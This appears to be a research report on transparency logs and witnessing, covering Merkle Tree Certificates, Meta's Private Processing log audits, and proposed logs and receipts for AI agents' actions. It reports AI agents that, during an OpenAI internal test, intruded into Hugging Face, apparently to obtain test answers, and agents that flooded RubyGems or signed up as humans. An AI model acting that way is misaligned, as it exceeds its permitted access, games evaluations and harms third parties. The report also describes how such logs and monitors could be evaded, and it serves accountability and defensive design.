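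Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) divides the launch into three phases. The first is an experiment with Cloudflare, in which an ordinary certificate backs every MTC. In the second, planned for the first quarter of 2027, Google will invite organisations that had a usable CT log in Chrome before 1 February 2026 to issue the first public MTCs. In the third, planned for the third quarter, other CAs can apply to join a new list of trusted issuers. Google wants applicants to be able to prove their reliability by running a mirror first, so copying competitors' logs could help a CA get onto the list.

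*First External Operators Apply to Chrome's Post-Quantum Certificate Test Program* (Ivezic, 2026) found two public applications. TrustAsia, a commercial CA in Shanghai, filed on 24 July, and Geomys followed a week later. Let's Encrypt has committed to Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) and was aiming for a staging system in late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027. DigiCert is taking part in the standards work and has published software for trying out MTCs (Trzupek, 2026, *A Hands-On Implementation of Merkle Tree Certificates for the Post-Quantum Web*). Cloudflare has announced that it will become a CA itself (*Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates*, 2026) and hopes to issue its first MTCs in the first quarter of 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates*).

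This respectable list is stronger evidence of interest in MTCs than of willingness to mirror rivals' logs. The experiment with Cloudflare covered about 1,000 websites and used only certificates without signatures, so it involved no outside mirrors. Until the second phase begins, competing CAs will have copied each other's logs only in tests.

### What a CA and one mirror could hide

To hide a fraudulent certificate for a bank's website, a CA needs one mirror that will cosign the log without publishing the record. One colluding mirror seems very few for a system that protects the whole web.

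DeBlasio answers that MTCs will be about as transparent as CT is today. This is right if the CA is dishonest, because a CA that runs a CT log can already use it for one of the two SCTs and needs only one other log operator to collude. MTCs compare less well if the CA is honest and a thief has stolen its key. To hide a certificate today, the thief generally needs two corrupt logs, but one corrupt mirror would be enough under the new rule.

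The CA could also try a split view without an accomplice by sending the fraudulent record to only one mirror. That mirror would cosign, and Chrome would accept the certificate, but the mirror would also publish the record.

A monitor that reads only the CA's own log would miss the fraud, so somebody has to check that mirror too. DeBlasio's talk said that identical mirrors save monitors work, because they need to download each record only once. Monitors can keep most of this saving if they compare root hashes from every mirror and download records again only where the hashes differ.

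Chrome could require more mirrors, but each would add 2,420 bytes to a standalone certificate. Apple appears willing to accept the extra size. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple will require three cosignatures and limit validity to seven days. If the CA's own signature is one of the three, a cheating CA will need two accomplices, and the signatures will again take up 7,260 bytes. The seven-day limit also means that a hidden certificate would be useful for only a week. Chrome strongly encourages the same limit but will allow 47 days.

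### The cost to small CAs

A CA's mirror grows as other CAs issue more certificates, even if its own business doesn't grow. A CA with a few thousand customers could have to copy every record from a CA as large as Let's Encrypt. The smallest CAs may therefore bear the largest burden for each certificate they sell.

The copying should be fairly cheap. MTC records leave out signatures and replace public keys with hashes, which DeBlasio estimated makes them 11 times smaller than today's CT entries. Operators can also delete old records. In the test, Google wants records kept for 14 days after a certificate expires, so even a 47-day certificate's record could be deleted after about two months. Google is also paying for much of the software. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* offers an early version of a mirror program and says a finished one will be ready by late 2026. Geomys runs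 a full CT log for about $10,000 a year plus staff time, so a CA could probably afford to run a mirror with smaller records.

The rest of the conversion may cost much more. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* calls it "a massive effort" that will leave the industry with two issuance platforms. Even Let's Encrypt is getting help with its MTC work. In November 2026, its parent organisation announced that the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, would invest over €1 million in the work through 2027, as carried by Newsroom America. A small CA without such a sponsor could keep selling ordinary certificates for some years, but it might eventually have to resell a larger CA's certificates. That would leave fewer independent companies for the mirroring rule to draw on, when the rule is meant to involve more of them.

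### One browser maker's power

Chrome's policy lets Google include or remove CAs at its sole discretion. In 2026, Chrome found that Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, hadn't complied with a new rule requiring CAs to use separate certificate hierarchies for websites from 15 June. According to the company's report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Chrome set a cut-off of 30 September, after which it would not accept newly logged certificates from that hierarchy. Firmaprofesional decided not to seek an exemption and said it would ask the browsers to remove its root. Logging made the cut-off convenient to enforce, because Chrome can use the date in a certificate's SCT to identify those logged too late.

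MTCs could concentrate power further. Google already runs a CA and employs people who write the standard and the software. With landmarks, its servers will also check the cosignatures for the browser, so users of up-to-date copies of Chrome will often depend on Google to check them properly.

Google consults the CAs it regulates. The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026) record that Chrome sent CAs a draft of its latest policy in October 2025, received about 80 questions from more than 20 of them, and changed some of the text before publishing it 109 days later. The consultation made the policy clearer and more predictable, but the CAs had no vote. At the same meeting, a CA representative told Apple that satisfying each browser's different requirements was becoming a burden.

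Other browser makers are a better check on Google. In March 2026, Mozilla and Apple had nothing to announce about MTCs, and Microsoft was still looking into them. By September, Apple had committed to them on stricter terms than Chrome's, and an Apple engineer is a co-author of the draft standard. Most websites need certificates that work in every major browser, so Google can't weaken the rules for everyone by itself. But each browser maker can still shut out a CA almost by itself, because few websites would buy a certificate that fails in Chrome or on an iPhone. Ivezic makes a similar point about TrustAsia and Geomys. Having more companies build MTC systems makes the technology less of a Google product, but Google still decides which CAs Chrome trusts.

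### Why CAs comply

CAs comply because a certificate that browsers reject is useless to their customers. The browser checks the certificate at every connection and rejects a bad one automatically, so nobody has to investigate or sue. Browser makers also don't depend on the fees that CAs charge, and Chrome could do without any one CA, even one as large as Symantec.

Google also ran logs itself when few others would, wrote free software, and started with a mild penalty on a small class of certificates. It can change the rules quickly because Chrome updates itself, but enforcement depends on those updates. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Chrome and Firefox both stop enforcing CT once their list of logs is 70 days old.

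CAs and browser makers also had a place to meet and agree on common rules, the CA/Browser Forum. It publishes its minutes and reminds members at meetings that they must follow an antitrust policy.

Finally, logging certificates revealed little that was secret, because websites show them to every visitor and search services were already collecting them in bulk. But a log of what an AI agent did in a customer's mailbox could reveal private information. A gatekeeper for agents could reasonably demand witnesses, which see only hashes, but a demand for public mirrors would probably fail.

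### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI agents

An equivalent of Chrome would need to control access to something agents can't do without, and be able to refuse an agent whose provider has no properly cosigned log. Four kinds of organisation nearly meet these conditions, though none seems to require such a log today.

App stores can reject an assistant's app, and phone users have few other places to get one. But a store reviews the app, while the agent usually runs on the provider's servers and may change daily without a new app version. Apple and Google could require proof of a cosigned log at each review, but that would show only that a log exists, not that it contains any particular action. An agent that businesses reach over the internet wouldn't go through an app store.

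Cloud companies host many agents and resell several providers' models, so they could require witnessing in their contracts, but their independence is doubtful. Google and Amazon both hold stakes in Anthropic and develop their own models, and Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI. Google also has mixed interests in the certificate business, and CT survived that. But a large AI provider can move to another cloud or build its own data centres, whereas a CA can't move its customers to another browser.

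Payment networks resemble browsers most closely. They approve or decline each transaction in seconds, and they already make merchants follow a common security standard for card data. A network could decline a purchase by an agent unless the request came with proof that the provider had logged it. But this would cover only agents that spend money, and the agents that flooded RubyGems didn't need to buy anything.

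Tool protocols have the widest reach. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for agents to call outside tools and data sources. Its maintainers could add a field for a log proof, but that alone wouldn't block agents that omit the proof. The MTC draft likewise defines cosignatures but leaves enforcement to browsers. For agents, whoever runs the tools, such as a code registry, a mail host or a bank, would have to enforce the requirement, and many of them would have to act together to put much pressure on a provider. They would also need faster witnesses, because a cosignature every seven minutes is too slow to approve actions one at a time.

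Whoever took on the job would have to deal with agents that can often sign up like any human user, without disclosing that they are agents. Chrome never had this problem, because websites present their certificates so that browsers will recognise them. A registry that demanded log proofs only from declared agents would give providers a reason not to declare them. Chrome's first step in 2015, which withheld only a privilege from unlogged EV certificates, suggests a way to start. A registry could keep tight limits on ordinary new accounts and let agents with cosigned logs publish more packages per day, so that providers would benefit from identifying their agents.

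## AI services whose logs are already kept or checked by outsiders

An AI provider can let an outsider keep its log without waiting for a gatekeeper. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, offers AI features such as summaries of unread messages. Before a phone sends any messages to Meta's AI servers, it checks that Cloudflare has signed for the servers' software. The log behind those signatures lists software, not actions, so it covers much less than an agent log would. But it is in daily use, and two security firms have examined how Meta relies on it.

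### How Private Processing works

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers normally can't read them. An AI model has to read a conversation to summarise it, and the larger models don't fit on a phone. Meta's Private Processing therefore runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the processor seals off so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to look inside. The processor also signs a hash of the software it is running, which lets the phone identify that software but not check whether anyone outside Meta knows it exists.

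The log fills that gap. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes the steps:

1. Meta archives a new software image and sends its hash to Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare adds the hash to a numbered and dated entry, called an epoch, and returns a signature.
3. When a phone connects, Meta's server sends it Cloudflare's signature and the processor's signed statement of what is running.
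4. The phone has Cloudflare's public key built in. It connects only if the signature is valid, the hashes match, the entry belongs to the right list, and Meta hasn't withdrawn the image or let it expire.

Meta logs five kinds of item. Researchers can inspect the programs, the lists of withdrawn items and the identities of approved processors. The public log has only hashes of the AI models and their prompts, and Meta shows the contents to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. There are twelve separate lists, including one for the trending topics the system uses. None records what a user asked or what the model answered. A log like this for OpenAI's agents could have shown which version was running in May 2026, but not what it did to RubyGems.

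Meta publishes its list of withdrawn items every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. A dishonest server could keep presenting an old list and go on using a withdrawn image for most of a day.

Meta also writes the WhatsApp app that makes these checks, so it is checking itself. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, points out that the app's source code isn't public and that verifying its behaviour would take a lot of analysis. If Meta released a version that skipped the check, someone would have to reverse-engineer the app to find out. Chrome's users are better placed, because the company that checks a website's certificate is usually not the one that issued it.

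### A log without a witness

Cloudflare operates the log, and Meta only writes the records. This is better than having an AI provider do both, but nobody witnesses Cloudflare's log. A witness couldn't do much anyway, because the log isn't a Merkle tree, so it has no consistency proofs. Meta describes it in a footnote as a simple log that a third party maintains.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, that this would allow Cloudflare to give one researcher a hash for epoch X and later give a second researcher a different hash for the same epoch. Nothing in the later epochs depends on epoch X, so the two researchers would discover the difference only by comparing every epoch one by one.

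They suggest linking the epochs. If $D_X$ is the log's hash at epoch X and $T_{X+1}$ is the next item, the next hash would be

$$D_{X+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(D_X,\ T_{X+1})$$

Two researchers with the same latest hash would then know they had the same history. Cloudflare could still maintain two chains, but comparing one researcher's latest hash with another's from the other chain would reveal this. For the longer term, Hess and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree, which would also allow ordinary witnesses.

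Meta replied that two separate companies would have to work together to compromise the current design, and that future versions would let people verify the log cryptographically. The reviewers gave the problem their lowest rating because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of their work. The footnote was still there in October 2026, more than a year after the review.

Accidents are a risk as well as collusion. If Cloudflare restored an old backup by mistake, as Venafi did, it might sign two versions of an epoch without anyone noticing.

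The phone also relies on Cloudflare's assurance that an entry is in the public list. It checks Cloudflare's signature but doesn't check the list, so the signature works much like a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). A Meta insider who stole Cloudflare's signing key could sign an entry for a malicious image without adding it to the list.

### What the two reviews found

Meta hired both firms. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 problems, of which Meta fixed 16. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks and reported 28. Meta fixed 16 of those, partly fixed four and left eight, all of which the firm considered minor. Several of the 28 concerned the log:

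| Weakness | What it made possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phones didn't check which list an entry came from | An insider could register malicious software in a test log that nobody monitored | Fixed |
| Entries never expired | An insider could keep using an old image with a known flaw | Fixed; images now expire after three weeks |
| The server started even when its log check failed | An altered model or prompt could go into service | Fixed |
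| Hashes of private folders left out the file names | An insider could swap files without changing the hash | Not fixed |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the software from its source | An insider could hide a small change in a compiled program | Partly fixed |
| Epochs weren't linked | Cloudflare could show people different histories | Not fixed |

The first three are ordinary programming mistakes, and each would have made the log nearly useless against this attack. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves. A test with one altered prompt, for example, would have revealed that the server ignored its own failed check. A company could easily announce an outside log and still have this sort of bug for years.

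The problem with file names is subtler. One folder contains two prompts, for summarising long and short conversations. Its hash is

$$H(H(\text{long prompt})\,\|\,H(\text{short prompt}))$$

The files are hashed in alphabetical order by name, but the names themselves aren't hashed. An engineer could rename the first file so that the program ignores it, and give the second file the name the program expects for long conversations. If the alphabetical order stays the same, the hash does too, even though the program now uses the wrong prompt. Hess and colleagues describe a worse case with a malicious model file, though Meta has since stopped using the file format that attack relied on. Hess and colleagues list the problem as resolved in their summary but as unresolved in their detailed results, and Meta replied that it is still considering longer-term fixes.

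An agent log could have the same fault. If a record's hash covered the text an agent sent but not the name of the tool that received it, the provider could later change the tool's name and claim that the agent had typed "delete all" into a search box.

Monitoring is also harder than for web certificates. A certificate is readable as soon as it is logged, but a researcher can learn nothing from a program's hash until Meta releases the program. Meta may hold back an image while a supplier repairs a security flaw, typically for up to 90 days. Images expire after three weeks, so one could enter and leave service before any outsider saw it. Hess and colleagues wanted Meta to commit to a maximum delay, and to pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes whenever it couldn't meet that limit.

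A researcher who has the program can still miss a backdoor. The reviewers give the hypothetical example of a startup program that compares only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32. It would behave normally in every ordinary test, but an insider could find, by trial and error, a malicious file whose hash matches in those 4 bytes. Meta now builds its software automatically from recorded sources, which makes such a change harder to hide from its own staff, but outsiders still can't rebuild the complete images and compare them.

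After the review, Meta extended the log to hardware and now records a hash of the certificate of each processor it has approved. A thief who extracted the secret key from an AMD processor could forge its signed statements, and researchers have published cheap ways to extract keys from older processors. Outsiders can check the log for processors known to be compromised, though they can't tell whether a listed processor is in Meta's data centres.

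### What keeps Cloudflare honest

The reviews show that Meta's software checks Cloudflare's signatures properly. Neither firm examined Cloudflare's own systems, so the reviews don't show how well Cloudflare guards its key or what it does before signing.

Bakos Lang and colleagues also note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. They conclude that users ultimately rely on the damage Cloudflare's reputation would suffer if anyone caught it helping Meta to attack them. That is a real deterrent for a company that sells security to many customers, but it depends on someone being able to catch Cloudflare, and the unlinked epochs make that harder.

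Cloudflare does something closer to a witness's job elsewhere in WhatsApp. When two people start an encrypted conversation, each phone gets the other's public key from WhatsApp. A false key could let an eavesdropper read their messages. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, call relying on WhatsApp for the right key an often overlooked form of trust. WhatsApp runs the key directory and Cloudflare audits it, whereas for Private Processing Cloudflare maintains the log itself. Because Cloudflare has a role in both systems, an attacker who got into Cloudflare might weaken both.

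Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may or may not do the same for their own private-computing services. That depends on whether the user's device refuses to connect without an outsider's signature on the log. If only the company signs its log, it could still show different versions to different users (a split view).

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Logs of what agents do are at a much earlier stage. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose checks for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation would certify its own agents, check the agents that call on it, and keep its own log of what those agents did there. Each entry records the agent, the AI model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details, so that an auditor can follow events without reading private data.

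They tested the design in a simulation of eight organisations with agents that handle student records. In one case, an agent asks another organisation to mark a student as graduated, and that organisation refuses to make the change. The log records only allowed actions, so this attempt would apparently leave no entry, though refused attempts might be the most interesting part of a dispute like the one over RubyGems.

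The organisation signs each entry, which contains the hash of the one before it. In the tests, this exposed every change to an existing entry but not the removal of entries from the end. If the organisation deletes the last three of 100 entries, the remaining 97 still form a valid chain. The organisation also has the signing key, so it could write a whole new history.

A witness that had cosigned the log at 100 entries would refuse to sign either version. For this to work, the log would have to be converted to a Merkle tree, or the witness would have to read the new entries to follow the chain. Nguyen and Husain mention independent witnesses as a possible improvement but haven't built them. Adding an entry took about 24 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

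The simulation also simplified the part that matters most for witnessing, because all eight organisations ran inside one program and wrote to one shared log. In a real deployment, each organisation would have its own log, and someone would have to recruit witnesses for every log.

### Sello

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) starts from the objection that the party whose conduct is in question writes the record, which also applies to OpenAI's internal review. It proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request writes the record instead.

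1. The agent's owner gives it a signed access token, which contains the owner's public encryption key and can list acceptable logs.
2. The agent presents the token to a service, such as a mail host.
3. The service carries out the request or refuses it. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what went in and came out.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a transparency log that witnesses cosign.
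5. The owner later searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The agent can't redirect its receipts to somebody else, because changing the key in the token would invalidate the token's signature. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because they don't have the service's key.

Encryption removes one of the main objections to public logs of agents' actions. The operator of a mirror could copy every receipt without learning what was in any mailbox. The operator could still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token, so a competitor could count how often a particular agent used a particular service.

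If NewCore had issued the tokens, and the calendars and mailboxes there had issued receipts, NewCore would have found 31 receipts for calls that the bots' own platform had not logged. Figuera suggests routinely comparing receipts with an agent's own account in this way. The comparison would have been harder at RubyGems, because an agent that signs up like a human user presents no such token and the registry wouldn't know whose key to use.

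The protocol needs little storage or computing time. A receipt is 467 bytes. In tests on a laptop, a service took about half a millisecond to produce one, and an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. The timings leave out sending receipts to a real log, since the tests used a stand-in.

A thief with a service's key can put any date on a forged receipt, so Sello sensibly has the owner go by the time at which the log added the receipt. The owner must then trust the log's operator, who sets that time. Dated cosignatures would help, because a receipt that first appears after Tuesday's cosigned checkpoint can't have been in the log on Monday.

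Witnesses don't detect when a log leaves receipts out of its response. If the log holds twenty receipts for a token and returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. To find the missing ones, the owner could download the whole log, or have services send receipts to several logs and search them all. Figuera also admits that an agent can avoid receipts by using services that don't issue them, and that a service can conspire with the agent's operator to issue false ones.

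Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems for agent receipts and concludes that none of them has the receiving service sign. Signet seems to be a partial exception, since the same paper describes a version in which the server signs its responses with its own key. Most of the others leave the signing to the agent or to equipment that the agent's operator controls.

### Who would run these logs

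| System | Who writes the records | Who keeps the log | Outside check on the log | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Processing | Meta | Cloudflare | Researchers; no witness | In service |
| WhatsApp's key directory | WhatsApp | WhatsApp | Cloudflare | In service |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | The organisation that the agent calls | The same organisation | None built | Simulation; no adopter named |
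| Sello | The service that the agent calls | An outside log; Rekor in the first version | Witnesses, none named | No service has adopted it |

Rekor is a public log from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. It could store Sello's receipts today, but it doesn't index them by token, so someone would have to build and run a search service on top of it. The protocol requires witnesses but doesn't specify who they should be or who would pay them.

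None of the four systems uses a direct rival as a witness. In both of the working systems, the outsider is a supplier. Cloudflare has no messaging app that competes with WhatsApp, so Meta could choose it without negotiating with a rival. Cloudflare also has an incentive to keep Meta as a customer.

Sello would come closer to involving rivals than the others. If an OpenAI agent read someone's mail at Google, Google would write and sign the receipt. Google would learn nothing new, because it had already handled the request, and it wouldn't have to vouch for anything in OpenAI's own log. That may be easier to ask of a competitor than witnessing, but Google would still be doing extra work for another company's customer. Figuera's answer to why any service would issue receipts in 2026 is "they wouldn't", unless a law requires it, payment systems require receipts before they settle, or customers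 start paying more for services that provide them.

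## What an AI provider gains and loses by witnessing a rival

An AI provider that joins a witnessing scheme makes two decisions that people often treat as one. It decides whether to cosign rivals' logs, and whether to keep a log of its own agents and submit it to outsiders. Cosigning takes few resources and reveals nothing about the provider's own agents, but a provider might see little reason to do it for a competitor, just as services have little reason to write receipts for another company's customers. Keeping and submitting its own log creates evidence that somebody may later use against the provider.

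The witness protocol lets a provider decide separately whether to keep its own log and whether to cosign its competitors' logs. A provider could cosign every competitor's log without keeping one, or collect cosignatures for its own log and never give any. A company lawyer who objects to the whole scheme is probably worried about the company's own log, which the company doesn't need in order to cosign competitors' logs.

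| | Cosigning a rival's log | Keeping a log and submitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | The rival may cosign in return; early notice if the rival's log breaks | Defence against false blame; customers' trust |
| Losses | A server to look after; blame for a bad cosignature | Records that a court can demand; clues to how busy the agents are; a larger system to run |

### What a rival sees when it cosigns

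The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* includes a sample request, which contains everything a log sends to a witness.

| Item | In the sample | What a rival can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Log name | example.com/behind-the-sofa | Whose log it is |
| Old and new size | 20,852,014 and 20,852,163 | The log has gained 149 records |
| Root hash | 32 bytes | Nothing readable |
| Consistency proof | Four more hashes | Nothing readable |
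| Time of arrival | On the witness's own clock | When the log's owner asked, and how often |

After a few months of such requests, a rival would have a good record of how busy the other provider's agents were, including whether a launch increased traffic. If the provider kept a separate log for each customer, the rival could count the customers too.

The hashes reveal nothing about the records as long as nobody can guess what the records contain. When a log grows from four records to five, the consistency proof is the hash of the fifth record. A rival could hash likely entries, such as "agent 12 read the calendar", until one matched. Adding 16 random bytes to each record before hashing it prevents this.

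A provider can't hide its log's size from a rival by choosing only neutral witnesses, because every customer who receives a proof also receives a checkpoint that states the size. Witnesses also don't check who is asking. Anyone with one old checkpoint can submit it with the wrong starting size, and the witness must reply under the protocol with the latest size it has signed. A rival that is also a customer could do this every minute.

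### Batching, fixed intervals and padding

Suppose a provider's agents take 620 actions between 9:00 and 9:10 a.m. and 45 between 3:00 and 3:10 a.m. The provider can hide the difference in stages.

If the rival batches its records, it requests one cosignature for all 620, so the witness can't see when in those ten minutes the agents were busy. If it also sends requests at fixed ten-minute intervals, even when nothing has happened, a gap between requests no longer reveals a quiet night. According to a comment in Sigsum's design notes (2021), some logs may issue a checkpoint every six hours whether or not they have grown. The witness can still subtract each log size from the next to find how many records were added, in this case 620 and 45.

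The provider can hide how many actions its agents take by padding every ten-minute batch to 1,000 records. It adds 380 dummy records to a batch in the morning and 955 at night, so the witness always sees the log grow by 1,000. If each record is 467 bytes, the size of a Sello receipt, the log grows by about 67 megabytes a day. If the agents take 1,300 actions in ten minutes, the provider has to either hold 300 back until the next batch or raise the batch size, and the witness can infer from a larger batch that something happened.

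The provider can add fewer records by putting each batch into a private tree and adding only that tree's root hash to the witnessed log. The log then grows by one record every ten minutes, or 144 a day, however busy the agents are. A customer's proof links the record to the private root, and that root to the log. The first link needs about 10 hashes if the private tree holds a thousand records and 20 if it holds a million, so customers could still estimate the volume unless the provider also padded the private trees.

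All these methods delay cosignatures by up to ten minutes, so a provider has to choose between hiding its volume and getting its records cosigned quickly.

Mirrors learn much more than witnesses because they copy the records. *Transparency Log Mirrors* also forbids a mirror to delete records unless the logs it serves have agreed on a retention policy. A rival that mirrored a log like the one Nguyen and Husain designed could see which tools were popular and when the provider changed models. Encrypting the records and padding them to the same length would hide most of this. Without these measures, a provider has good reason to accept a rival as a witness but not as a mirror.

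### What Hugging Face could and couldn't reconstruct

A provider's own log is most useful to it when someone blames its agents for something. An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, illustrates how much a victim can establish without such a log. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 9 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events, from which the company had reconstructed a timeline and a list of the credentials involved. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was, or even whether the model was a hosted one or one that anybody can download.

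*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline by matching its own records with logs the agents had left on an outside machine, but it could retrieve only some of those logs. It had to infer the agents' purpose, which was apparently to get the answers to the test.

Other facts had to come from OpenAI. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) lists several, including that the agents had entered four accounts at four outside services. In late July OpenAI still hadn't said exactly when it realised its own models were responsible. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) points out that this doesn't prove no data left.

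OpenAI and Hugging Face did not discover until 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. That day, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

A cosigned log at OpenAI would have helped with some of this. OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, so it could have logged each command the models issued. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have sent every large provider a few of the commands it had recorded, and OpenAI could have searched its log for them. An ordinary log would have been enough for that search, but cosignatures would also have proved that the matching records dated from the days of the intrusion and had not been changed since. The search would have found nothing if OpenAI had logged only its customers'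 agents and not its own tests.

OpenAI's witnesses would probably not have detected anything. The 17,600 actions over four and a half days average about 160 an hour, less than half a percent of the growth of a log that gains a million records a day. A witness gets early notice of a broken log, because a failed proof reaches it before anyone else, but it is not alerted to a misbehaving agent. To address that gap, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests compulsory incident reports among organisations whose agents share an environment. Without them, an organisation may find out about a failure only when the failure reaches its own systems.

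A provider that Hugging Face had wrongly suspected that week would have had a harder task than OpenAI. An ordinary transparency log offers no short proof that a record is absent, so the provider would have had to let an investigator search everything its agents did in those days. The investigator would still have had to trust that the log was complete. Figuera mentions logs that return a signed statement that their search results are exhaustive, but here the suspect would be the one signing. A cosigned log is therefore a better defence for a provider that disputes what its agent did than for one that denies the agent was its own.

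Two logs can disagree even when both appear credible. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) describes a case in which a customer's system attests that it blocked an action, while the provider's records show that the action took effect. Neither log can settle the dispute, so the paper has both sides name an incident coordinator and an adjudicator in advance. If witnesses had cosigned both logs at the time, the adjudicator could at least rule out that either side had rewritten its log afterwards.

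### Evidence that its owner can't take back

In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, which American lawyers call discovery. A provider's agent log would be an obvious target, and the more useful its contents are to engineers, the worse some of them could look in court. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. If an agent considered taking someone's password and rejected the plan, a safety engineer would see that as a good sign, but an opposing lawyer could use the record against the provider.

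This drawback is easy to overstate, because providers already keep ordinary logs that courts can also demand. Cosigning also removes any chance to quietly edit a record or claim that it is unreliable, but an honest provider loses little by this. The larger drawback is recording more than it otherwise would.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for collecting evidence about AI agents in which each company would publish its log's root hashes continuously but disclose the records only under legal process. The hashes are small enough to keep for years, while a company could delete the records on a schedule. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which *HANSARD* describes as short compared with how long lawsuits take. A provider that deleted everything at six months would limit what a court could demand, but it would also lose the evidence it could use to defend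 itself.

A witness has far less to hand over, only checkpoints and perhaps some failed requests. Its main risk is being blamed over a cosignature. A cosignature vouches only that the log is append-only from the witness's "local vantage point", as a message on Sigsum's mailing list put it in 2022. If a log that Google had cosigned turned out to be full of lies about OpenAI's agents, the public might not realize that Google hadn't vouched for its contents. A witness that signed two histories after restoring an old backup would be at fault, and would have trouble showing that it was an accident. Legal protection could reduce this risk, but probably not the embarrassment.

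Customers' trust must be weighed against all this, but it is hard to measure. Brian Kuan wrote an open-source program that records an agent's actions in a chain of hashes. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, he explains why companies that sell agents would want such a log: "Vendors volunteer because it closes deals". He also says his adopters are mostly engineers and security researchers trying the program out, and he hopes to earn money by running witnesses. His argument is plausible, since a customer has little reason to believe a log that only the seller has checked, but a handful of early users can't show how many deals such a log closes.

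### The payoffs for two providers

Suppose there are only two providers, A and B, and no other witnesses. Each can take part, which means keeping a log, submitting it and cosigning the other's, or it can stay out. The numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units:

- Keeping and submitting a log costs 6, mostly for the legal risk.
- Cosigning the other provider's log costs 1.
- A cosigned log is worth 4 to its owner, and a log without a cosignature is worth nothing.

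If both take part, each gets $4 - 6 - 1 = -3$. The last two columns add a gatekeeper, such as a code registry or payment network, that imposes a penalty of 5 on any provider without a cosigned log. In each pair, A's result comes first.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 5, with a neutral witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take part | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 |
| Only A takes part | −6, 0 | −11, −5 | −2, −5 |
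| Neither takes part | 0, 0 | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

Without a penalty, each provider does better by staying out, whatever the other does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, similarly warn that if safety checks in general make an agent slower and more expensive, careless competitors will have the advantage. They propose safety certificates that let safer agents charge more. In this example, the two providers would gain from taking part together only if a cosigned log were worth more than 7 to its owner, instead of 4.

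The penalty makes taking part worthwhile only if the other provider also takes part. If B takes part, A gets −3 by taking part and −5 by staying out, so A takes part. If B stays out, A gets −11 by taking part and −5 by staying out, so A stays out too. Taking part alone is worse because a log that nobody cosigns carries the legal risk and still incurs the penalty. Both providers could therefore stay out indefinitely and incur the penalty, although both would be better off taking part. A gatekeeper that relied on rivals to witness each other could penalize every provider and still get no logs.

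A neutral witness that cosigns for free removes this trap. A and B can now each get −2 by keeping a log, whatever the other does. The last column assumes that they don't cosign each other's logs, since one neutral cosignature satisfies this gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper required more cosignatures than the neutral witnesses could provide, A and B would need each other's cosignatures again.

### When reciprocity sustains itself

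Suppose both providers already keep logs and only have to decide whether to cosign each other's. In a single round, each is better off by 1 if it refuses, whatever the other does. But a log keeps needing new cosignatures, so a provider that refuses today can lose the other's cosignatures from tomorrow.

Let *c* be the cost of cosigning, *v* the value of being cosigned, and *p* the chance, after each round, that there will be another. If one refusal ends the arrangement for good, a provider does better to keep cosigning when

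$$\frac{v-c}{1-p} \ge v, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge \frac{c}{v}$$

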